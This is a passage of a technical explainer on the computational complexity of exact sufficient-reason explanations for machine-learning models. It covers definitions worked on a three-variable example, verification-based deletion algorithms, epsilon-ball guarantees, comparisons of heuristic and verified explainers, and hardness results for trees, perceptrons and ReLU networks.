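# Computational limits on exact sufficient-reason explanations and what they mean for verified interpretability

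## Sufficient reasons and the complexity classes used to grade them

A sufficient reason explains a single decision of a machine-learning model. It is a set of input features (pixels, test results, answers on a form) whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. An auditor reviewing a rejected loan application might ask which parts of the application were enough to settle the decision, and whether anyone can prove it. Whether a proof is feasible depends largely on computing time, so researchers have studied the question with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that grades problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size.

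*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates sufficient reasons with a journal that rejects papers by machine. The editor tells an author that the paper was rejected because it had more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11pt. If this is a sufficient reason, no change to anything else in the paper could have prevented the rejection.

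### The definition, on three variables

Take a model to be a function f that assigns an output to every input x = (x1, ..., xn). Barceló and colleagues restrict features and outputs to 0 and 1, which keeps the mathematics clean. A partial input gives values to some features and leaves the others blank, and a completion is any full input that results from filling in the blanks. Write x_S for the values that x gives to the features in a set S, and z_rest for the values that some other input z gives to all the remaining features. Then S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

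for all z, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x).

The condition means that every completion of x_S gets the same output as x. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) states it in this form for features of any kind, including continuous ones.

A small function is enough to show how the definition behaves. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, use

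f = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3),

which outputs 1 when the first two features are both 1, or when the third is 0. They draw it as a logic circuit and also as a neural network. With ρ(t) = max(t, 0), the "rectified linear unit" (ReLU) found in many networks, the expression 1 − ρ(1 − ρ(x1 + x2 − 1) − ρ(1 − x3)) gives the same output as f on all eight inputs. The trick works for circuits in general, which is why hardness results about logic formulas carry over to neural networks.

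At the input (1,1,0) the output is 1. The output stays 1 whenever the third feature is 0, whatever values the first two take, so {3} is a sufficient reason. The output also stays 1 whenever the first two features are both 1, so {1,2} is another. Feature 1 alone is not sufficient, because (1,0,1) gets output 0, and neither is feature 2 alone, because (0,1,1) also gets output 0. Both {1,2} and {3} are therefore subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make them insufficient. The set {1,3} is sufficient but not subset-minimal, because feature 1 can be removed. A smallest sufficient reason is one with the fewest features, which here is {3}. A smallest reason is always subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal reason can have more features than a smallest one, as {1,2} does. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because the full set of features is always sufficient.

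A contrastive reason instead identifies what would have to change to flip the output. It is a set S of features for which some z satisfies f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x), where the features outside S keep their values from x. At (1,1,0), changing feature 3 alone gives (1,1,1), and the output is still 1. Changing features 1 and 3 together gives (0,1,1), and the output becomes 0. Changing features 2 and 3 together also flips the output. The subset-minimal contrastive reasons are {1,3} and {2,3}.

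Each set in one list, {3} and {1,2}, shares a feature with each set in the other, {1,3} and {2,3}. This must be the case, because if a sufficient set and a contrastive set had no feature in common, one could flip the output without changing the sufficient features, which contradicts their being sufficient. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows more fully that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive reason, and that the same holds with the roles exchanged. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out a consequence, that a feature occurs in some subset-minimal sufficient reason if and only if it occurs in some subset-minimal contrastive one. At the input (0,1,0), for instance, both lists shrink to {3}, so features 1 and 2 appear in neither.

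### From circuit design to classifiers

The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. Logicians call a set of conditions an implicant of a formula if together they guarantee that the formula is true, and a prime implicant if none of them can be removed without losing that guarantee. The function f has two prime implicants, "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" and "x3 = 0". According to *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), electrical engineers used prime implicants to minimise circuits, AI researchers to diagnose faulty devices, and reliability analysts to list the smallest combinations of events that could make a system fail.

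A prime implicant is defined for the whole function. It explains a particular decision only if the input also satisfies it, a distinction that *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) makes explicit. For example, "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" is a prime implicant of f, but it does not explain the decision at (0,1,0), because x1 = 0 there.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced prime implicants as explanations of classifier decisions in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They translated a probabilistic classifier into a decision diagram that gives the same output on every input, then computed the explanations from the diagram. One example is a university admissions model with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time applicant, entrance exam passed, and good grades. An applicant with all four is admitted, and the decision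 has three subset-minimal sufficient reasons: (1) work experience and good grades; (2) work experience, a first application and passing the exam; and (3) a first application, passing the exam and good grades. A larger example predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, the model's decision had 30 such reasons, the shortest of which fixed nine votes.

The translation can take a great deal of computation, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided it by encoding a small neural network as a system of constraints. A general-purpose solver then searched for an input that agrees with x on S but gets a different output. If the solver proves that no such input exists, S is sufficient. Dropping features one at a time and repeating the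 check yields a subset-minimal set. On the same congressman's votes, four separately trained networks had subset-minimal reasons of only three to five votes. Ignatiev and colleagues took this as a possible sign that networks generalise better, but it could also just mean that the models compute different functions. A sufficient reason is specific to one model, and a second model trained on the same data may have quite different ones.

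Sufficient reasons go by several names. Shih and colleagues call them prime-implicant explanations, and Ignatiev and colleagues call them abductive explanations. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses "sufficient reason" only for subset-minimal sets, while Barceló and colleagues use it for any sufficient set, minimal or not. The broader definition is more convenient for studying computational complexity, because whether a set is sufficient and whether it is minimal are separate questions.

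### Why anyone wanted a guarantee

By 2018, popular ways to explain a model's decision included saliency maps and LIME. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how strongly the output responds to it, often using gradients. LIME perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Ignatiev and colleagues objected that such methods offer no guarantees about the quality of their explanations.

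Anchor is the tool whose explanations come closest to sufficient reasons. Its forerunner, described in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looks for a short rule with high precision, meaning that most inputs satisfying the rule get the same output as the original input. It estimates precision by sampling, so it can establish only with high probability that the rule holds for most inputs. The published definition of an anchor is stronger, requiring that changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) therefore concludes that a set of features meeting this definition should pass an exact test of sufficiency.

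Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran that test on boosted trees, models that add up the scores of many small decision trees. In their example, a model that sorts animals into classes labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchor explains the label with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the original dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. An exact method returned six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, and a tail. They tested Anchor on five datasets. On two of them, more than 99% of its explanations had a counterexample somewhere in the input space, and on two others more than 80% did.

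These figures count an explanation as wrong if any possible input is a counterexample, however rare or absurd, and Anchor aims by default for 95% precision, not 100%. The results are much better when the check is restricted to plausible inputs. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports a similar comparison in which the checker could use background knowledge about the data. Correctness was then mostly above 80% for SHAP (a method that gives each feature a numerical share of the credit), 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME. But a user given one of these explanations still cannot tell whether it is correct.

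Verified interpretability is the attempt to close that gap by pairing an explanation with a checkable guarantee about the actual model. A proof about a simpler substitute, such as the one LIME fits, would not count, and neither would good results on sampled inputs. The guarantee covers what the model does, not whether it is right. A lending model that rejects applicants on bad grounds still has sufficient reasons for its decisions, and an auditor would presumably want to see them.

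### Correct, minimal, usable

People expect at least three things of an explanation, and these are easy to confuse. It should be correct, meaning that the features it names force the output. It should also be minimal, with no unnecessary features, and a person should be able to use it.

Correctness is easy to achieve without the other two, since the whole input is always a sufficient reason but an uninformative one. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* also reports that the vast majority of the correct explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor were not minimal, so an exact method could still cut features from them. The reptile rule, by contrast, is short and readable but false.

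Minimal reasons are not necessarily usable either. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. The subset-minimal reasons covered 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500. The procedure tried to delete pixels starting from the top left corner, so the reasons for a "1" or a "3" consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. Ignatiev and colleagues called this result "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but conceded that it might not satisfy some users. When they tried deleting pixels far from the centre first, they got images they thought more reasonable. Both sets of reasons were sufficient and subset-minimal, so there is no mathematical basis for preferring one to the other.

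One problem is that the definition fixes features at their exact values. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) discusses a decision tree that answers yes for a person aged 42 with a body-mass index of 28. Once the tree's thresholds divide each number into ranges, the only sufficient reason is the entire input, which is age 40 or over and an index between 27 and 30. But a weaker condition also guarantees a yes: the person is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25. Most people would find this condition far more informative, but a list of feature values cannot express it.

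Researchers commonly use an explanation's size as a proxy for its usability. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), for example, counts explanations as succinct when they have seven features, give or take two, a figure from the psychology of memory. Size is measurable, and Bassan and colleagues cite experiments in which condition-like explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour better than lists of importance scores did. But finding out whether people can use an explanation requires testing it with people. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their complexity measure is *the* right notion of interpretability. Complexity theory gives definite results only about correctness and minimality.

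### Grading the questions

With n yes/no features, there are 2^n possible inputs. Three features give only eight, few enough to try them all, but a black-and-white image of 784 pixels gives 2^784, a number with 237 digits. Complexity classes group questions by whether they can be answered much faster than by trying every input. Most of these classes are defined for yes/no questions, so "find the smallest sufficient reason" becomes "is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?", asked for different values of k.

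Computing f on (1,0,1) takes one pass through the formula and gives 0. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the problem's size, and this is the usual stand-in for "feasible". Evaluating a circuit or a network on a single input is well within that limit.

Changes to features 2 and 3 can flip the decision at (1,1,0), and evaluating f once, at (1,0,1), proves it. Deciding whether such a flip exists is a problem in NP, which means that every yes answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Finding the proof may be harder. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1.

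*Is {1} a sufficient reason?* No, and this time (1,0,1) proves the no-answer. The class coNP consists of questions whose no-answers have short proofs, and Wäldchen and colleagues note that checking sufficiency is one of them. An auditor can therefore refute a false explanation with a single input, but confirming a true one requires excluding every counterexample. For {1,2} that means checking two completions, and in a large model it means checking astronomically many, unless some argument covers them all at once.

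*Is there a sufficient reason with at most one feature?* Yes, {3}, but confirming that {3} is sufficient is itself a coNP question. Questions of the form "is there a choice such that every response passes a quick test?" belong to the class Σ2P. Formally, Σ2P contains the problems that could be solved in NP with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step.

*With only feature 1 fixed, do at least 70% of the completions keep the output at 1?* Three of the four completions do, so the answer is yes, at 75%. Questions like this, which compare a count with a threshold, belong to the class PP. Its standard problem is whether most inputs make a circuit output 1. (For f they do, five out of eight.) Computing the count itself is a #P problem. Random sampling estimates such proportions well, but a PP problem requires an exact answer. If the threshold were exactly 75%, sampling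 could not settle the question, because it cannot distinguish 75% from a proportion just below it. In a model with hundreds of features, the difference may be one completion in an enormous number.

*Is there a single feature that keeps the output at 1 with probability at least 80%?* The answer is again yes, because feature 3 does so with probability 100%, while features 1 and 2 each reach only 75%. This problem takes a guess followed by an exact count, and it belongs to NP^PP, the class NP with an oracle for PP. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* compares problems of this kind to searching for a good plan or schedule when judging its quality requires a calculation with probabilities. Wäldchen and colleagues similarly attribute the NP part to the many candidate subsets and the PP part to checking any one of them. Questions of this type arise for δ-sufficient reasons,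 which only need to hold with a set probability δ.

Polynomial time lies inside both NP and coNP, and both of those lie inside Σ2P. For the counting classes, Darwiche (2020) states in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* that NP lies inside PP and PP lies inside NP^PP. A 1991 theorem of Seinosuke Toda implies that Σ2P also lies inside NP^PP. Most researchers believe that these containments are strict, but nobody has proved it for any of them, not even for polynomial time and NP.

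A problem is *hard* for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, so that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. It is *complete* for the class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it, in which case the class describes its difficulty about as exactly as the theory allows. Both terms apply to whole families of models of growing size, not to a single instance. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ2P-hard for logic formulas in general, but it takes only a few lines for f at (1,1,0).

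## Checking a subset and shrinking it to a minimal one

Every exact method for finding sufficient reasons relies on checking whether holding a set S of features fixed forces the output. For neural networks, this check is an instance of neural network verification, a problem for which engineers already had tools. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and determines whether any input in the region produces that output. For the check on S, the region contains every input that agrees with x on S, and every output other than f(x) is forbidden. S is sufficient if the verifier proves that no input in the region produces a forbidden output, and insufficient if it finds one that does.

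The same translation works for other models. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes it for boosted trees. Each path through a tree becomes a rule, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50k, this tree contributes 1 to the score". A solver receives all these rules, the values of the features in S, and the negation of the model's decision. If no input satisfies all of them at once, S is sufficient.

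### Why proving is harder than refuting

Barceló and colleagues classify checking whether a subset of features is a sufficient reason as coNP-complete for ReLU networks with yes/no features. The problem is in coNP because a single counterexample refutes a false claim of sufficiency. With continuous features, the short proof that a claim is false can be the pattern of which ReLUs are on. Fixing that pattern makes the network a linear function, so linear programming can quickly find a counterexample if one exists for that pattern.

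The check is also coNP-hard, because a fast way to check sufficiency would give a fast way to decide whether a logic formula φ is false for every input, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. Given φ, we build a ReLU network that computes it, in the same way as for f = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), and evaluate the network on the input of all zeros. If the output is 1, φ is true for that input, so it is not false everywhere. If the output is 0, we check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for that 0. With nothing held fixed, every input is a completion, so the empty set is sufficient exactly when φ is false for every input.

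Papers on verification usually call their problem NP-complete because they count finding a counterexample as the yes-answer, but the problem is equally difficult. This difficulty applies to the worst case, and a later section discusses which restrictions on the network would remove it.

A proof has to cover every completion, but it does not have to check them one at a time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) illustrates the usual shortcut with a toy network that takes three inputs between 0 and 1 and computes a score for each of two classes. The input (0,1,1) gets scores of 15 and 46, so the network chooses class 2. If features 2 and 3 stay at 1 while feature 1 varies from 0 to 1, the hidden neuron that computes 2x1 + 2x2 + x3 takes values between 3 and 5. Carrying such intervals through to the output shows that the class 1 score lies between 15 and 22 and the class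 2 score between 46 and 55. The class 2 interval is entirely above the class 1 interval, so the network chooses class 2 for all of the infinitely many values of feature 1, and {2,3} is sufficient.

This shortcut can fail to prove a true claim. It combines the worst case of every neuron, even when no single input produces all of them together, so the final intervals may overlap although no counterexample exists. Verifiers therefore use tighter bounds. When those are still inconclusive, they split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen ReLU's input is negative and it outputs 0, and one where its input is not negative and it passes the value on unchanged. The bounds are tighter within each case. This technique, called branch and bound, can produce as many as 2^k cases when k ReLUs are undecided, which is how the worst-case hardness appears in practice.

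Verifiers usually stop after a time limit, so they can answer "unknown" as well as "sufficient" or "not sufficient". A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. A time limit makes a verifier incomplete but doesn't affect its soundness.

### Deleting features one at a time

Given a way to check one set, a simple procedure finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, adapted it from a 1991 method for finding minimal contradictory sets of linear constraints. It works as follows:

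1. Start with S as the set of all features, which is always sufficient.
2. Take the next feature i, in some chosen order, and check whether S without i is sufficient.
3. If it is, remove i from S permanently. If it is not, keep i.
4. When every feature has had its turn, return S.

Each feature gets one check, so an input with n features needs n checks.

The proof that the result is subset-minimal depends on monotonicity, which here means that adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. This holds because if S is sufficient and T contains S, every completion of x_T is also a completion of x_S, so it gets the same output as x. Now suppose the algorithm returns S, and let i be any feature in S. When the algorithm tested i, its current set T contained all of S, and it kept i because T without i was not sufficient. If S without i were sufficient, then by monotonicity T without i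 would be too, which is a contradiction. So no single feature can be removed. Nor can several, because the remaining set would be a subset of S without i for some i, and if it were sufficient, S without i would be too. S itself is sufficient because the algorithm moved only from one sufficient set to another.

The argument requires exact sufficiency. It fails for explanations that only have to hold with high probability, because adding a feature to such an explanation can lower that probability.

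The table below runs the algorithm on f at the input (1,1,0), where the output is 1, in two different orders.

| Order | Feature tried | Set to check | Result of the check | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | {1,2} | sufficient | {1,2} |
| | 1 | {2} | (0,1,1) gets output 0 | {1,2} |
| | 2 | {1} | (1,0,1) gets output 0 | {1,2} |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2,3} | sufficient | {2,3} |
| | 2 | {3} | sufficient | {3} |
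| | 3 | empty set | (0,1,1) gets output 0 | {3} |

Both answers are subset-minimal, but {1,2} is twice the size of {3}. The run that ends at {1,2} gives no indication that a smaller reason exists.

The algorithm finds a counterexample for each feature it keeps. In the run that ends at {1,2}, the counterexample (0,1,1) differs from (1,1,0) in features 1 and 3, so {1,3} is a contrastive reason. The counterexample (1,0,1) likewise gives {2,3}. Wu and colleagues point out that the user gets these examples of how the decision could change without extra computation.

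Because the order matters so much, they choose it with a heuristic. They alter one pixel at a time, measure how much the network's confidence in its answer drops, and try to delete the least influential pixels first. They tested this against 100 random orders on each of ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. The heuristic order almost always gave a smaller explanation, often a much smaller one.

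The algorithm is slow partly because its checks depend on one another. Checking every feature separately, in parallel, would be faster, but deleting all those that pass is unsound. For f at (1,1,0), each of the three features passes on its own, since {2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2} are all sufficient, yet deleting all three leaves the empty set, which is not. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) contrast this with keeping every feature that fails, which is safe. If deleting a feature from the current set breaks sufficiency, then by monotonicity that feature must stay even if others are deleted, so one can confirm any number of such features in parallel.

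Another way to save time is to delete a batch of features and check the result with a single query. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that finds such batches by binary search. If a batch fails the check, VeriX+ halves it and tries again. This gives the same explanation as deleting features one at a time in the same order. In a later comparison on a network with 20 ReLUs, it cut the average time per MNIST image from 183 seconds to 65.

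### Restricting the guarantee to a small ball

So far the features outside S could take any value. Most systems for neural networks allow them to change only slightly. For a chosen radius ε, the condition becomes

for all z with |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every feature i, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x).

The inputs z that meet the condition form a "ball" around x. If S is empty, checking it means checking local robustness, the property verification researchers have studied most, so their tools apply directly. The deletion algorithm and its proof also carry over, because monotonicity still holds within the ball. Wu and colleagues argue that allowing every possible input is unnecessary and unrealistic. Most possible 784-pixel images, for example, are noise.

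However, the restricted guarantee is much weaker. A pixel that the explanation leaves out may still be important, since the proof shows only that small changes to the omitted pixels, even all at once, do not change the prediction. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel can become very dark grey but not white. A sticker on a traffic sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so the guarantee does not cover it. For a rejected loan applicant, the guarantee would mean that slightly different answers to the omitted questions would not have helped, but twice the income might have.

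The size of an explanation also means little without the value of ε. In one *VeriX* example, no change of up to 1% alters the network's classification of a "0", so the explanation at that radius is empty. Bassan and colleagues found that on MNIST, with the same network and method, reducing ε from 0.012 to 0.007 shrank the average explanation from 219 pixels to 59. The explanations were shorter because they only had to guarantee the classification against smaller changes.

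Some of the radii in use are extremely small. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, Bassan and colleagues used ε = 0.001 because they found the network "not very robust". If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they commonly do, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. The ball then contains no 8-bit image except the original, and every other input the guarantee covers is one that such a file cannot store.

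Even without a ball, the guarantee concerns only the predicted class. Chagas and colleagues point out that a single explanation can cover inputs that the model classifies with near certainty and others that it barely places in the same class. In their experiments on boosted trees, the lowest confidence among the covered inputs was often far below the model's confidence in the decision being explained. When they also required a minimum confidence, the explanations became only modestly longer.

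### What the systems can do

*VeriX* combined the deletion algorithm with Marabou, a verifier that is complete given enough time. Its explanation of a handwritten "2" includes many background pixels as well as the strokes of the digit, because the network can rule out a "0" or a "3" only if certain pixels are not white. Wu and colleagues also applied the system to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from wing-camera images. Those explanations included the centreline and the empty area at the bottom of the image where a line could have been.

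Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the complete verifier with one that only computes bounds. When that verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps the feature, so the explanation remains sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. On MNIST the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331, but the system could handle a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs, taking about two and a half hours per image. Most later work has tried to improve this trade-off between network size and explanation size.

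*Explaining, Fast and Slow* verifies a smaller network first. It merges neurons that behave similarly and adds enough slack that the small network's output intervals always contain the original network's output. Any set of features sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the small network yields a counterexample, the algorithm tests it on the original. If it is a counterexample there too, the feature being tested for removal stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and checks again.

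The toy network from earlier shows why this can help. After a simplified version of the merging, with features 2 and 3 fixed, the score for class 1 lies between 12 and 28 and the score for class 2 between 31 and 59. These intervals are wider than before but still do not overlap, so the small network is enough to prove {2,3} sufficient. With only feature 3 fixed, they widen to 4–28 and 17–59 and overlap. Splitting one merged neuron back off narrows them to 8–22 and 37–55, which proves that {3} is sufficient on its own. In their experiments, Bassan and colleagues started with 10% of the neurons and added 10% at each refinement. This reduced the average time per image by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

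*FAME* removes many features at once by bounding their combined effect. For every wrong class, a bounding method calculates the gap by which the right class is sure to lead, and how much each feature could narrow that gap if it were free to vary. Suppose that the gaps for two wrong classes are 10 and 20, and that three features could narrow them by (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). Freeing the first and third features could narrow the gaps by up to (5, 11), which leaves the right class ahead of both. Freeing the second as well could narrow them by up to (12, 15), which is more than the first gap, so the second feature has to stay for now. Adding the effects together avoids the mistake of freeing several features at once because each passed a separate check. *FAME* then recalculates the bounds and repeats the process, and an optional final pass with VeriX+ makes the result subset-minimal.

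Boumazouza and colleagues report consistently smaller explanations than VeriX+, but theirs were smaller in only three of the four comparisons. Their method was also faster in those three, though only slightly in one case. In the fourth, a fully connected network on GTSRB, their explanations averaged 333 features, compared with 313 for VeriX+, although their method took 9 seconds instead of 56. The two methods can end at different minimal sets, just as the two orders did for f, so neither is guaranteed to find the smaller one.

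*FAME* also produced explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. The repeated batch step took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The paper reports a lower average of 241 pixels for the complete pipeline and does not explain the difference. These explanations are minimal only relative to the bounding method, so a more precise verifier might free more pixels.

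De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested much larger networks. Their system, FaVeX, reuses the case splits from one query in the next. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the previous near miss and varies only the newly freed features. This made the computation up to 13 times faster on networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times faster on networks with 100. But on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, ordinary deletion took four hours per image on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The verifier found no counterexamples, so it kept each pixel in the explanation only because the check on that pixel timed out.

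De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the procedure so that undecided pixels remain free to vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On MNIST, the explanations then had an average of 207 pixels with a counterexample (the set C) and 249 undecided ones. Together, the two sets are provably sufficient. The counterexamples show that removing any one pixel from C leaves a set that is not sufficient. So C is subset-minimal if it is sufficient by itself, but the verifier could not decide whether it is. Separating C from the undecided pixels is still useful to a reader. In one example, the pixels in C pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another, while the full explanation covered a large part of the image.

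The following results come from different networks, radii and computers, so they indicate what is feasible but do not rank the systems.

| Source | Data and network | ε | Average features kept | Average time per image | Subset-minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST, small | 0.05 | 181 | 175 s | yes, if no check timed out |
| Wu and colleagues | GTSRB, small | 0.005 | 357 | 854 s | yes, if no check timed out |
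| Bassan and colleagues | MNIST, layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 204 | stopped at 100 s | not at the time limit |
| Bassan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 308 | stopped at 1,000 s | not at the time limit |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, with VeriX+ | MNIST, small convolutional | 0.05 | 114 | 34 s | yes, if no check timed out |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, with VeriX+ | GTSRB, small convolutional | 0.01 | 322 | 138 s | yes, if no check timed out |
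| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min | no |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 230,000 ReLUs | 0.063 | 733 | 109 min | no |

Sources disagree about how large a network can be before minimality is out of reach. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier systems could compute subset-minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, and only sufficient ones for larger networks. This is the most defensible figure. Bassan and colleagues claim provable minimality for networks with well over a thousand neurons, but their proof that the procedure ends at a subset-minimal set assumes that the verifier settles every query. Minimality requires a counterexample for each feature in the explanation, and a time limit or a loose bound can leave a feature in place without one.

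Changing the model's design can reduce the computation these checks need. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers models that add up the outputs of many small networks, each of which takes only one feature as input. The verifier only has to check these small networks, and the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) extends the approach to models in which features interact, but reports that verifiers "still do not scale to state-of-the-art neural networks".

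### How often heuristic explanations fail

Exact checks can also be used to evaluate explanations produced by other methods. Anchor did badly when Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva checked its explanations of boosted trees in 2019, as did heuristic methods in later tests on neural networks.

Wu and colleagues computed Anchor explanations for 100 MNIST images and 100 traffic signs, then replaced the rest of each image with content from other images in the same dataset. After 10 replacements per image, the model's prediction had stayed the same for 85 of the MNIST explanations and 72 of the traffic-sign explanations. After 1,000 replacements, it had stayed the same for only 37 and 15. In one case, the model classified a "keep right" sign with a new background as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence. Further replacements could still change the predictions for the remaining explanations,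 so sampling cannot show how many of them would pass an exact check.

Bassan and colleagues ran their verifier on explanations from Anchor and from SIS, another method that looks for sufficient sets by sampling. They used 100 images from each dataset. The percentages that passed were:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |

These figures could understate or overstate how many explanations are sufficient. The verifier computes bounds on the output, so some explanations that did not pass may be sufficient even though it could not prove it. It also considered only changes of up to 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10, so an explanation that passed could still fail under larger changes. An explanation with a counterexample within those limits also fails over the full range of inputs.

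Anchor took about a second or less per image, whereas the verified explanations took two minutes on MNIST and almost three hours on GTSRB. But SIS, another sampling method, took more than five minutes per image on MNIST, over twice as long as the verified method.

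## Finding the smallest sufficient subset

The deletion algorithm removes every unnecessary feature, but it does not always find the smallest reason. For f at (1,1,0), it returned {1,2} in one order and {3} in another. Trying every order would find the smallest one, but n features have n! orders. Checking sets in order of size is not much better, since a 784-pixel image has about 2 × 10^22 sets of ten pixels. Monotonicity, which made the deletion algorithm work, helps little here because a set of ten pixels that fails the check rules out its subsets but no other set of ten.

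For a size limit k, the question is whether

there is a set S of at most k features such that, for all z, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x).

Checking whether a given set S is sufficient involves only a "for all" condition on its completions. Minimising also asks whether there is a set of k features that meets this condition, which gives the "exists, for all" form of Σ2P. Even a correct guess at S must be checked against every completion, and proving that no such S exists requires a counterexample for every set of k features.

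This places the problem in Σ2P for any model that is quick to evaluate. Whether it is that hard depends on the kind of model.

### Four questions about three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues classified this question and three related ones for three kinds of model. The first is decision trees and free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. In both, no path can test the same feature twice. The second is the perceptron, which adds up weighted features and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and the third is the multilayer ReLU network.

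| Question | Trees and free diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this subset sufficient? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient subset of at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ2P-complete |
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How many completions get output 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

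Checking a subset on a tree or diagram means removing every branch that contradicts the fixed features and seeing whether all the leaves still reachable have the same label. For a perceptron, it means setting each free feature to the value that counts most against the decision and seeing whether the total stays on the same side of the threshold. For a network, the check is the verification problem from the previous section.

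An algorithm can find the smallest change that flips a decision tree's output by working upwards from the leaves and recording at each node the fewest changes that lead to a leaf with the other label. For a perceptron, it is enough to change features in order of their contribution to the decision, largest first, until the output flips. For a neural network, a single evaluation verifies that a given change flips the output, so deciding whether such a change exists within a given size limit is in NP.

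Finding the fewest features to change to flip a network's output is also NP-hard, because it includes the vertex cover problem of deciding whether some k vertices of a graph touch every edge. For any graph, we can build a network that has one feature per vertex and outputs 1 when every edge has at least one end set to 1. The network outputs 0 when all features are 0, and the fewest features we must switch to 1 to flip that output is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

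Counting completions is easy for a tree because each leaf accounts for a known share of them, and a similar calculation works for a diagram. For a perceptron, it is as hard as counting knapsack solutions, which are the subsets of a list of numbers whose sum stays within a limit. For a network, it includes counting the inputs that satisfy a logic formula, the standard #P-complete problem. Both the perceptron and network problems are #P-complete, but a fast algorithm can approximate the perceptron's count to within any chosen percentage, while under standard assumptions none can do so for networks.

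In the row on smallest sufficient subsets, the perceptron entry follows from a simple method, which a later section explains. You rank the features by their contribution to the decision and take them from the top until they guarantee it. The hardness results for trees and networks are each proved by reduction from a problem already known to be hard.

### From dominating sets to decision trees

The translation for trees starts from a directed acyclic graph. Such a graph has vertices joined by arrows, and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. A set D of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside D has an arrow to it from a vertex in D. Deciding whether a directed acyclic graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices is NP-complete.

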